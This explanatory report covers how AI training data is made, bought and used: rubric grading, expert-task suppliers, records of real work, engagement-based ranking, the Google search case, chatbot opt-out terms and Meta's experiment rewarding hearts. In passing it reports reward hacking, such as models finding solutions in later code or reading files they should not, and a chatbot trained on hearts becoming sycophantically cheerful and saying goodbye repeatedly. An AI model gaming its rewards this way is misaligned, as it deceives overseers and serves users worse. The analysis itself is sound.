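Muse-Spark-1.1, a model from Meta, found a balance of zero in both the ledger and the main accounts, and concluded that they agreed. It had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees. A checker that only compared the two balances would have passed this answer.

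The answer misses the main point but still scores 11 out of 24, or 46%, because the rubric counts every criterion equally. If the two central criteria were worth ten points each and the others one, the score would be 26%. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), another set of finance tasks, weights its criteria, giving 15 of 100 points to profitability and earnings quality and 10 to the quality of the report. Weights matter more in training than in testing because a model may learn to collect the easy points.

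Rewarding only perfect scores would avoid that problem but leave models little to learn from. In July 2026, the best of nine models met 56.4% of the criteria on average. On 58% of the tasks, no model earned a perfect score in any run, so the models would have learned nothing from those tasks under such a reward.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash does the grading. Benchek and colleagues checked it on 1,687 criteria that three experts had also judged. The experts agreed with one another 92.8% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's comparisons. Narrow criteria like these are easier to agree on. The grader matched the experts' majority view 97.1% of the time, but if its errors were independent, a rubric with 14 criteria would still contain at least one wrong grade about a third of the time. The grader is given only the final answer, so its grades don't show whether the model worked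 the figure out or found it in a file it shouldn't have opened.

Training on such tasks can improve a model. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Mercor trained an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks, and its first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. The test was presumably Mercor's own *APEX-Agents* (2026), which also has 480 tasks, written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. A buyer would therefore want to see a similar gain on tasks from another source.

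### What tasks cost and who sells them

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though complex software work can reach $20,000. At the usual prices, Mercor's 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. The simulated software costs extra, at around $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights, which keep a task from competitors, cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence.

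The most detailed recent financial figures are for Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports them from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from foundation model developers, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

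| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Revenue earned in six months, before paying contractors |
| Mercor | About $205 million | What remains of that after paying them two-thirds |
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026 revenue multiplied by 12 |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion | Revenue earned in 2024 |
| Scale AI | Over $29 billion | Valuation when Meta invested in 2025 |

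The $2 billion is Mercor's June revenue annualized, not its actual revenue for a year. It implies about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the first half. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. That valuation is 10 times the annualized revenue but about 30 times what would be left after contractor pay.

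The figures for Surge and Scale come from 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a long industry report. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, says the company has been profitable almost from the start. Handshake, which began as a careers network for students, and Snorkel AI, which began with software for labelling data automatically, also sell expert data. Investors valued Snorkel at $1.3 billion in 2025, but valuations are a poor guide to sales.

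Mercor's clearest weakness is that it depends on a few customers. Meta stopped working with it after a security breach in March 2026 and had not returned as of July. Developers can also make their own tasks, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their priorities secret. Cursor can build tasks from its users' coding work. In material for investors, Mercor forecasts that foundation-model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and that its margin will reach 56%. Mercor also bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces, partly because these may replace some human feedback.

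Chinese developers are customers too. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported by EconoTimes. The figure covers all kinds of labelling and came from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is hard to reconcile with Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which puts China's core budget for advanced data at one to two billion yuan (roughly $150–300 million), though the two figures may count different things.

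Mercor's share of this trade looks small. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) reports that China provided about 2% of the company's revenue in the second quarter, or at most about $12 million. But Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year and is seeking more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government should use existing law to stop such sales. If it did, suppliers would lose some revenue and Chinese developers would have to build up suppliers of their own.

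### Selling records of real work

Invented companies are less messy than real ones, so some suppliers buy the records of actual businesses. Ooak, a Paris start-up, licenses emails, chats and project files from companies with 50 to 500 employees and turns them into training environments for US developers. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reports that Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal and has signed about 70 organisations. The $100 million is again an annual rate, based on average revenue over two months, which implies about $17 million in total for those months. Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, adds that Ooak says it profits on every deal.

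These records are behaviour data, like the chatbot logs described earlier, but the supplier selects them and links them to outcomes. For example, Ooak can connect a stock order to the record of whether the goods reached the warehouse, which gives a checker a known outcome to compare against.

硅星人Pro reports that in China, one record of a user's behaviour costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150–440), and a complete recording of a task at work costs around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). Some suppliers buy the files of bankrupt companies. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. But files rarely explain why somebody made a decision, so experts still have to add the reasons. A recording also shows only how one person did the task. If a model tries a different approach, the environment has to simulate the result.

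Ooak lets each company choose which records to share, replaces each person's name with a substitute that stays the same across all the files, and has staff check for identifying details. The company must approve the data before a developer gets it. Consistent names make the data more useful because a reader can still follow each person through the files, but they also make people easier to recognise. In a firm of 60, anyone who knows the business could probably identify the finance director from a few months of emails.

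The employer agrees to the sale, but employees, customers and suppliers wrote many of the messages and may never hear about it. When a company has gone bankrupt, few people are left to object. A careful buyer would ask what the staff were told, remove all personal and medical information, and agree on what happens if someone demands deletion after training.

Synthetic records avoid much of this. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) contains 45 audit tasks and 45 tasks on reviewing that work, set in six invented companies. Licensed auditors wrote or reviewed the reference answers. Its developers used real data under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one real record can affect the result. This protects people better than changing their names, but it probably also removes some of the oddities that make real records worth buying.

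### How buyers catch bad supplies

A faulty checker can reject good work or accept bad work. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks, and 硅星人Pro reports that 59.4% of 138 tasks examined had substantial faults. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Models can also exploit a checker, which is known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models finding the solution in later versions of the same code, and called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment.

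Before buying a task, a developer can run its checker on the expert's answer, a different correct answer, a polished but wrong answer and a blank page. Only the first two should pass. If no model solves a task, a second expert should try it without seeing the answer, because the task may be impossible.

Synthetic work sold as human work is harder to spot. Z Finance describes an order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming answers at 50 yuan each. Subcontractors passed it down until students were doing the work for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Since the buyer inspected only 3 to 5%, the contractor prepared the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts. Checking 3,000 of the 100,000 answers is plenty if the buyer picks them at random after delivery, so that the supplier can't guess which ones the buyer will read.

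Model-written data isn't necessarily bad, as the experiments with rewritten web pages showed. But a buyer who pays for an expert and gets another model's output has overpaid, and may have unknowingly broken that model's terms of use.

Some suppliers also publish a difficult benchmark and then sell practice material drawn from the same source. Training on this material raises scores on that benchmark but may not improve the model's performance elsewhere. Large buyers therefore run ablation tests on each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. The buyer should choose the test tasks and keep them from the supplier. The same data can help one developer's model and not another's. Ooak now trains small models itself to see which records are worth offering.

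### Pay and working conditions

Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but far fewer work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. Many presumably work part-time. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that highly qualified people take the work to pay tuition or earn extra income.

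凤凰网 reports on Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. An advertisement offering copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. She had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took hours. Nobody told her who the client was. She liked the work and thought it paid well, and she had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

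The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. Afraid that this job would disappear too, she worked until she had to sleep. The task was to assess real users' conversations with a chatbot, so the users' privacy was at stake as well as hers. Many of them were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

One worker's account can't show how common this is, but suppliers have reasons to work this way. Orders arrive and end suddenly, and contractors cost nothing between projects. Monitoring helps catch people who paste in a chatbot's answers, which Barber and Denain's interviewees named as a problem. At $45 an hour, with two-thirds of the price going to contractors, a $200 task pays for about three hours of work and a $2,000 task for about 30, including review. A buyer who pushes the price down mostly cuts those hours. For some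 of its work, Handshake instead employs about 800 experts full-time, according to Z Finance.

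## How platform businesses learn from user behaviour

Suppliers such as Ooak pay for records of what people did at work. Search engines, social networks and shops get records of their users' behaviour free, as a by-product of running the service. They log what each user saw, in what order, and what the user did. They train a model on the log to predict what users will do next, then rank items by the value of the predicted actions. They compare the new ranking with the old one in an A/B test. If the new ranking performs better, they show it to all users and train the next model on how users react to it.

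### Ranking by predicted actions

The model receives facts about the user, the item and the moment, and gives a probability for each action that matters to the service. Training uses the same error as pretraining, applied to what the user actually did. A feed then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(hide).

Suppose a feed has room for one more post, and there are three candidates. The last three columns show each candidate's score under three different sets of weights for a like, a reply and a hide.

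| Post | Like | Reply | Hide | Weights 1, 2, 0 | Weights 1, 10, 0 | Weights 1, 10, −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photos | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Political complaint | 8% | 4% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Bread recipe | 12% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The photos rank first with the first set of weights, the complaint with the second and the recipe with the third, although the predictions stay the same. More data improves the predictions, but someone still has to decide how much a reply counts relative to a like. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a like 0.5 and negative feedback, such as muting the author, −74. Those weights would also put the recipe first here.

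For advertising, the simplest score is the expected revenue from showing an advertisement once, which is the bid per click times the probability of a click. If a shoe shop bids $4 and its advertisement has a 1% chance of a click, the score is 4 cents. If a bookshop bids $1.50 and its advertisement has a 4% chance, the score is 6 cents, so the bookshop wins despite its lower bid. In a common type of auction, the bookshop pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score, which here is $1.

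A wrong prediction costs the service money. If the bookshop's true chance of a click is 2%, the service earns 2 cents per showing from the bookshop. With the right prediction, the shoe shop would have won at $3 a click, and the service would have earned 3 cents. A shop can rank its own products in much the same way, using the profit on a sale in place of the bid.

### Correcting for position

The log records reactions to what the service chose to show, so it isn't a fair sample of what users like. Items at the top get more clicks partly because more people look at them. A simple click model separates the two effects:

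P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(click if the user looks).

Suppose users look at the first result 80% of the time and the fifth 20% of the time. They click page A 24% of the time when it is shown first, and page B 10% of the time when it is shown fifth. Among users who looked at the result, the click rates are 30% for A and 50% for B, so B should probably rank higher. The equivalent correction in training is to count each click on the first result as 1.25 clicks and each click on the fifth as 5.

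To estimate how often people look at each position in a list of search results, a service can swap results at random for a small share of searches. If users click the same page 24% of the time in first place and 6% of the time in fifth, first place attracts four times the attention. Giving more weight to clicks in less-viewed positions corrects for this difference but also magnifies accidental clicks. In a position that only 2% of users look at, one accidental click counts as 50, so engineers usually cap the weights and accept some remaining bias.

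The top search result has an advantage beyond being seen. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched and, for some of them, secretly swapped Google's top two results. People still favoured whichever result came first, even when the second was more relevant, apparently because they trusted Google's order.

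### Items that nobody has seen

An item that the service never shows gets no clicks, and the model may rank it low as a result, which keeps it from being shown. A short trial can also mislead, because an item that users would click 3% of the time has a 54% chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 showings. If the service drops the item at that point, it won't collect the data that would show the item's value.

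The usual correction is exploration. The service reserves some recommendation slots for items it knows little about, or gives those items a ranking bonus that shrinks as it collects more data on them. This makes recommendations slightly worse for today's users but better for later ones, so a short A/B test mostly detects the decline in quality.

A recommendation model can increase comments while reducing views of new videos. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested on two apps with 400 million daily users. In one test, the new model handled every request from 1% of users. Comments rose by 29% on the main app and 17% on Kuaishou Lite compared with the previous version, but views of new videos fell by 45% and 37%. If that drop continued, new creators would have less reason to post, though a test on 1% of users can't measure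 that effect.

### When a click doesn't mean satisfaction

People click on a misleading headline and leave at once. They also read the answer on the results page and click on nothing, which looks like failure in the log. Services therefore distinguish short visits from long ones, count hides and complaints against an item, and survey some users. (A second message to a chatbot is ambiguous in the same way.)

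Time spent favours long videos, which can collect more minutes than short ones even if people like them less. Kuaishou corrects for this by comparing each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If a user watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and 17 of 20 past viewings of videos of similar length lasted no longer than that, the score is 0.85. If the user watches 90 seconds of a ten-minute video, and only 6 of 20 comparable viewings were that short, the score is 0.30. Raw watch time would have favoured the second video. In training, Kuaishou treats roughly the top-scoring quarter of viewings as successes and explicit dislikes as failures, and ignores everything else.

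An A/B test can show that a new ranking caused more clicks, but not that more clicks are good. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Microsoft concluded that it should look at how often users came back, since someone who finds answers quickly has a reason to return.

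### How much more data helps

Extra clicks help a service less when it already has many for the same query. Suppose users click a result 10% of the time. After 100 showings, the typical error in the measured rate is 3 percentage points, and after 1,600 it is 0.75 points. For a very common query, going from 1 million to 16 million showings reduces the error from 0.03 points to less than 0.01, which will rarely change the ranking.

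*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) compared people's assessments of results from Google, Bing and Cliqz, a small German search engine. With enough data, Cliqz produced results of similar quality to Google's, and the overall gap between them came from rarer queries. An experiment that kept Cliqz's algorithm the same and varied only the amount of data confirmed the result. The experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies, whose engineers and algorithms also differ. The assessors judged results without personalisation, so the study does not measure any benefit Google gets from knowing the user.

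Schaefer and Sapi studied that gain in *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), using Yahoo's search logs. Results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when the search engine had longer histories for those people. A rival with the same number of searches but no user histories would therefore learn more slowly. They measured quality by clicks, so the study has some of the problems described above.

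The kind of data also matters in retail forecasting. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for many lines of merchandise. In theory, the errors should shrink with the square root of both the number of weeks of history and the number of products, so four times the history would halve that part of the error. In practice, more weeks of history improved a product's forecasts, with diminishing returns, but more products in the same category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Forecasts also improved over the years even after the researchers controlled for the amount of data, and they attributed this to better models and technology. Because Amazon hadn't withheld data at random, the study is weaker evidence of cause than the Cliqz experiment.

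A buyer should therefore check what a behaviour log contains on the queries, users or products where the model is weak, because even a billion more records of common searches, such as those for the weather, will not help much.

### Click data in United States v. Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Google had paid Apple and others to be the exclusive default search engine, which brought it queries that its rivals never saw. According to the ruling, Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

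Google trains Navboost, which uses counts of the pages people click for a given query, on 13 months of data. Bing would need more than 17 years to receive that much data, according to the court's later ruling on remedies, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google therefore collects about 16 times as much data per month. The Cliqz results suggest that most of this data's value lies in rare queries.

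Clicks also help Google decide which pages to put in its search index and how often to revisit them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) heard testimony about an "80–20 problem", in which a company with enough capital can fairly soon build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the other 20% require obscure pages that it may not know exist. This matters for chatbots too, because they now look up current pages to answer questions. An OpenAI witness said access to the data behind Google's index would speed up work on ChatGPT's own index.

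Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default positions altogether. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its data:

| Data | Must Google share it? |
|---|---|
| List of indexed pages and addresses, with duplicates marked | Yes |
| When Google first saw and last crawled each page | Yes |
| Spam scores and mobile or desktop labels | Yes |
| Specified records of searches, clicks and hovers | Yes, with privacy safeguards |
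| Scores for a page's quality and popularity | No |
| Advertising data | No |

The distinction is roughly between what Google gained from its volume of users and what its engineers built. Mehta found that the quality score comes mostly from sources other than user data, such as links between pages. The government hadn't shown how much the popularity score depended on user data, so Mehta left that score out.

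The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment on 5 December, sets the conditions for receiving the data. Recipients must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show each year that they still plan to compete. They may use the data to improve a search engine, search advertising or a general question-answering AI product, but may not sell or share it without permission. They can license Google's search results for five years while they improve their own. The judgment lasts six years.

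*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that sharing click data will change the market much. In an experiment with desktop users in the United States, requiring Google users to make an active choice of search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. Among those who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% then preferred to keep it. Using Microsoft's search logs, the researchers also estimated that access to Google's clicks and queries might have only a limited effect on market shares. But a newcomer without Bing's large index and years of click data could gain more, especially on rare queries.

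Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that remedies aimed at one market miss part of the problem, because a company can use data from one service to improve another. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the size of this effect. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

Both sides have appealed. Enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the finding thrown out, arguing that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For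 Search Appeal*. They are also still arguing in the trial court about what the remedies require. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused enforcers of seeking measures beyond the original order. Companies hoping to use Google's data can't yet count on getting it.

### Using reactions as the reward

A service can train its ranking model directly on users' reactions, or it can first train a reward model to predict those reactions and then train the ranking model on its scores. In the first version of Kuaishou's OneRec, the recommender generated new lists of videos and a reward model scored them. This took so much computing that the engineers could do it for only 1% of users. For the second version, they also tried using the watch-time score described above as the reward. Every change below is relative to the first version.

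| App and measure | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou, watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Kuaishou, comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Kuaishou Lite, time in app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Kuaishou Lite, watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Kuaishou Lite, comments | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

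On watch time, direct feedback did slightly better on the main app, but the reward model did better on Kuaishou Lite. The difference on the main app is less than three seconds for somebody who watches for an hour a day. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest gaps may be noise. The gap in comments is much larger, which is consistent with the reward model combining several goals while the direct reward came mainly from playing time.

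The source of the recommendations mattered more. When the team trained only on reactions to the older recommendation system, comments fell by about 5% on both apps. When it used about the same number of examples but included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6% and 5%. A log from another company's service also records reactions to a different system's recommendations, so it may be less useful.

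Real feedback only partly protects against reward hacking. Kuaishou's engineers argue that it avoids the problem because there is no reward model to exploit, but treating watch time as a measure of satisfaction is still an assumption, and a recommender can find videos that people watch and later regret. In the main live test, time in the app rose by 0.467% and 0.741%, while the company's seven-day measure of retention rose by only 0.069% and 0.034%. The engineers acknowledge that their reward uses fixed rules to connect short-term watching with long-term value.

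### What people do and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement to users' stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers collected tweets from the timelines of 806 Twitter users. Each user rated about ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and about ten of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Their ratings included how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

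Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones. Engagement ranking therefore worked reasonably well in general but failed on political tweets, which an average over all tweets would have hidden.

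The researchers then ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because users tended to prefer tweets from their own side. The study covers only Twitter, now X, during one period, and the platform has since changed its algorithm.

There is still a good case for using engagement data. It covers nearly every item and user at almost no extra cost, while few people will answer a survey about each post. People's stated preferences also reflect who they would like to be. Someone may ask for more documentaries and then watch football every evening, and it isn't obvious that the service should overrule that choice.

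Removing engagement ranking doesn't reliably improve a feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). Users spent much less time on the platforms, which might be good for some of them, but they also saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes didn't change measurably.

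A service can use both measures. It can survey a small random sample of users, train a model to predict their answers from behaviour, and add the predicted answer to the ranking score with its own weight. The surveys have to continue, because once the prediction affects the ranking, the ranking will start to favour items whose predicted answers are too high.

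## Using a service's own traffic to train its model

Chatbot developers can learn from their users as search engines and shops do, but chatbot logs contain medical questions, draft contracts and family quarrels as well as clicks. A developer has to know what its users have agreed to before deciding how to use this data.

### What users have agreed to

Most large consumer chatbots train on conversations unless the user objects. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and adds that Meta's rules vary by country and that users in the European Union can object. Business accounts usually have the opposite default, as does most paid use through an API, the interface that lets another company's software call a model. The table gives the main terms from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025)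 and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Service | Training on personal accounts | How long the company keeps chats | Business accounts and API |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Saved chats stay in the history; temporary chats last up to 30 days | Off by default |
| Claude | On unless the user turns it off | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Off by default |
| Gemini | On by default for adults | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Off for paid API use, on for most free use; separate terms for work accounts |

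Paying for a personal subscription doesn't change these defaults. Google's help pages for Gemini don't distinguish between free and paid plans, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Anthropic used to train Claude only on the chats of users who had opted in. It presented its 2025 change as giving users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

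Opting out of training has exceptions, and the rating buttons are the easiest to miss. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, the whole conversation may be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a Gemini user sends feedback, Google may also use the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including uploaded files. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for the company's business products, so an employee who presses thumbs down could allow training on a conversation that the employer wanted to exclude. A company that wants none of its text used in training has reason to warn its staff about this. OpenAI may also train on sessions in its programme for sensitive security work, whatever the user's setting.

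Opting out generally applies only to the future. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training, but this can't undo what a finished model has already learned from them. The longer a company stores chats, the more a breach can expose. Barrett reported one such leak in September 2026 (*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*).

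GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, adopted the same default for its Copilot assistant in April 2026. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not Business or Enterprise. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it may train on code from them that Copilot processes while somebody is working. GitHub reports that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees led users to accept more suggestions in several programming languages.

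Business accounts are mostly excluded, so the traffic a developer can use underrepresents the professional work its model does. This is one reason to buy work records from suppliers such as Ooak. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may need more than its own users' permission to train on their traffic. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid customers to use the service to develop competing models, which could rule out training a rival chatbot on logged Gemini answers.

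### Prompts, examples and rewards

One way a developer can use the earlier question about lisinopril and ibuprofen is to keep it as a prompt, discard the old answer and have the current model write new ones for a reward model to score. OpenAI did this with customers' prompts for InstructGPT. The developer needs no reaction from the user, and the prompts match what people really ask.

A service can also use a conversation as an example for its model to imitate, but somebody has to improve the model's answer first, because training on the original mostly reinforces what the model already does. Google's reviewers, for example, suggest better responses to some Gemini chats, and Google uses their suggestions to train its models.

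The third option is to turn the user's reaction into a reward. The developer chooses a reaction, removes private data from the logs and fits a model to predict that reaction. The developer then combines this prediction with other rewards, trains the language model on them and tests the result on a fraction of users.

Private data is probably most dangerous in examples the model is trained to imitate, because it learns to reproduce their text. A phone number left in an example could appear in an answer to a stranger. When user reactions serve as rewards, the language model usually learns from its own responses, although the reward model was still trained on the original conversations. Google disconnects chats from user accounts before contractors see them, but this doesn't remove names that users typed.

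### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues followed most of this procedure with the Meta AI chatbot. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to collect, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down by checking which users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. For the same increase in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down. If 30% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who leave hearts may already like chatbots more, so the result doesn't show that earning hearts makes users come back.

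If users heart one message in every thousand, a service with a million messages a day would take 100 days to collect 100,000 distinct hearts, and a service with 10,000 messages a day would take 27 years. If Meta's team repeated examples to help raise the share of hearts in its training set to 10%, it needed fewer distinct hearts.

The predictor is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart, given the response, the latest prompt and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Hearts are 100 times as common in its training set as in live traffic, so its raw estimates are far too high. Dividing the odds by 111 corrects this, so an estimate of 10% becomes 0.1% and 50% becomes 0.9%. The correction doesn't change which response scores higher, but it is needed to forecast the number of hearts.

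To check the predictor, the team used it to score ten earlier models' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those models had produced in live A/B tests. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still good enough to stop a bad release before any user sees it. But none of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the predictor may be less reliable for a model trained to raise its predicted score.

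The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Separate reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the one that scored best, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A run took 256 processors one to two days, which would cost roughly $12,000 to $25,000 at $2 per processor-hour, a rate inferred from Olmo 3's figures.

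| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness. They preferred the version with the lower weight.

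Hearts are so rare that even a large test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Each version answered at least a million prompts. At exactly a million, the three versions would have received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 1% to 19% for the second version's gain over the first, and about 19% to 37% for the third's. The intervals should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent, but one user may send dozens.

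The main visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

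Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, since annotators would presumably mark down a goodbye mid-conversation. They had less success correcting the predictor's bias against justified refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward. The live test measured hearts, which the training also rewarded, so it doesn't show that users got better answers.

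### Feedback in the next message

Users also react in words, for example by writing "that's not what I asked". In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such comments in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% contained negative feedback, 1% contained positive feedback and 82% contained neither.

This is far more feedback than Meta's hearts provide. At these rates, collecting 100,000 positive or negative comments would take only about 560,000 follow-up messages. Nearly all of those comments would be complaints, so collecting 100,000 positive ones would take 10 million follow-up messages.

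A language model sorted each follow-up into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues discarded most of the ambiguous messages in the middle. Because praise was rare, they also counted relevant follow-up questions as a positive sign. The follow-up "Ok but can I take one tonight?" might therefore count in favour of an answer about ibuprofen that never gave a clear yes or no. The process produced 186,000 labelled responses.

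The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that a response belongs above each of the three boundaries between the remaining four levels. Its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 2.7. Unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, these scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, so a developer can use the same cut-off for every prompt.

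On standard tests, the results are mixed. The table compares WildReward with two conventional reward models, both from 2024.

| Test | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | ArmoRM, 8 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
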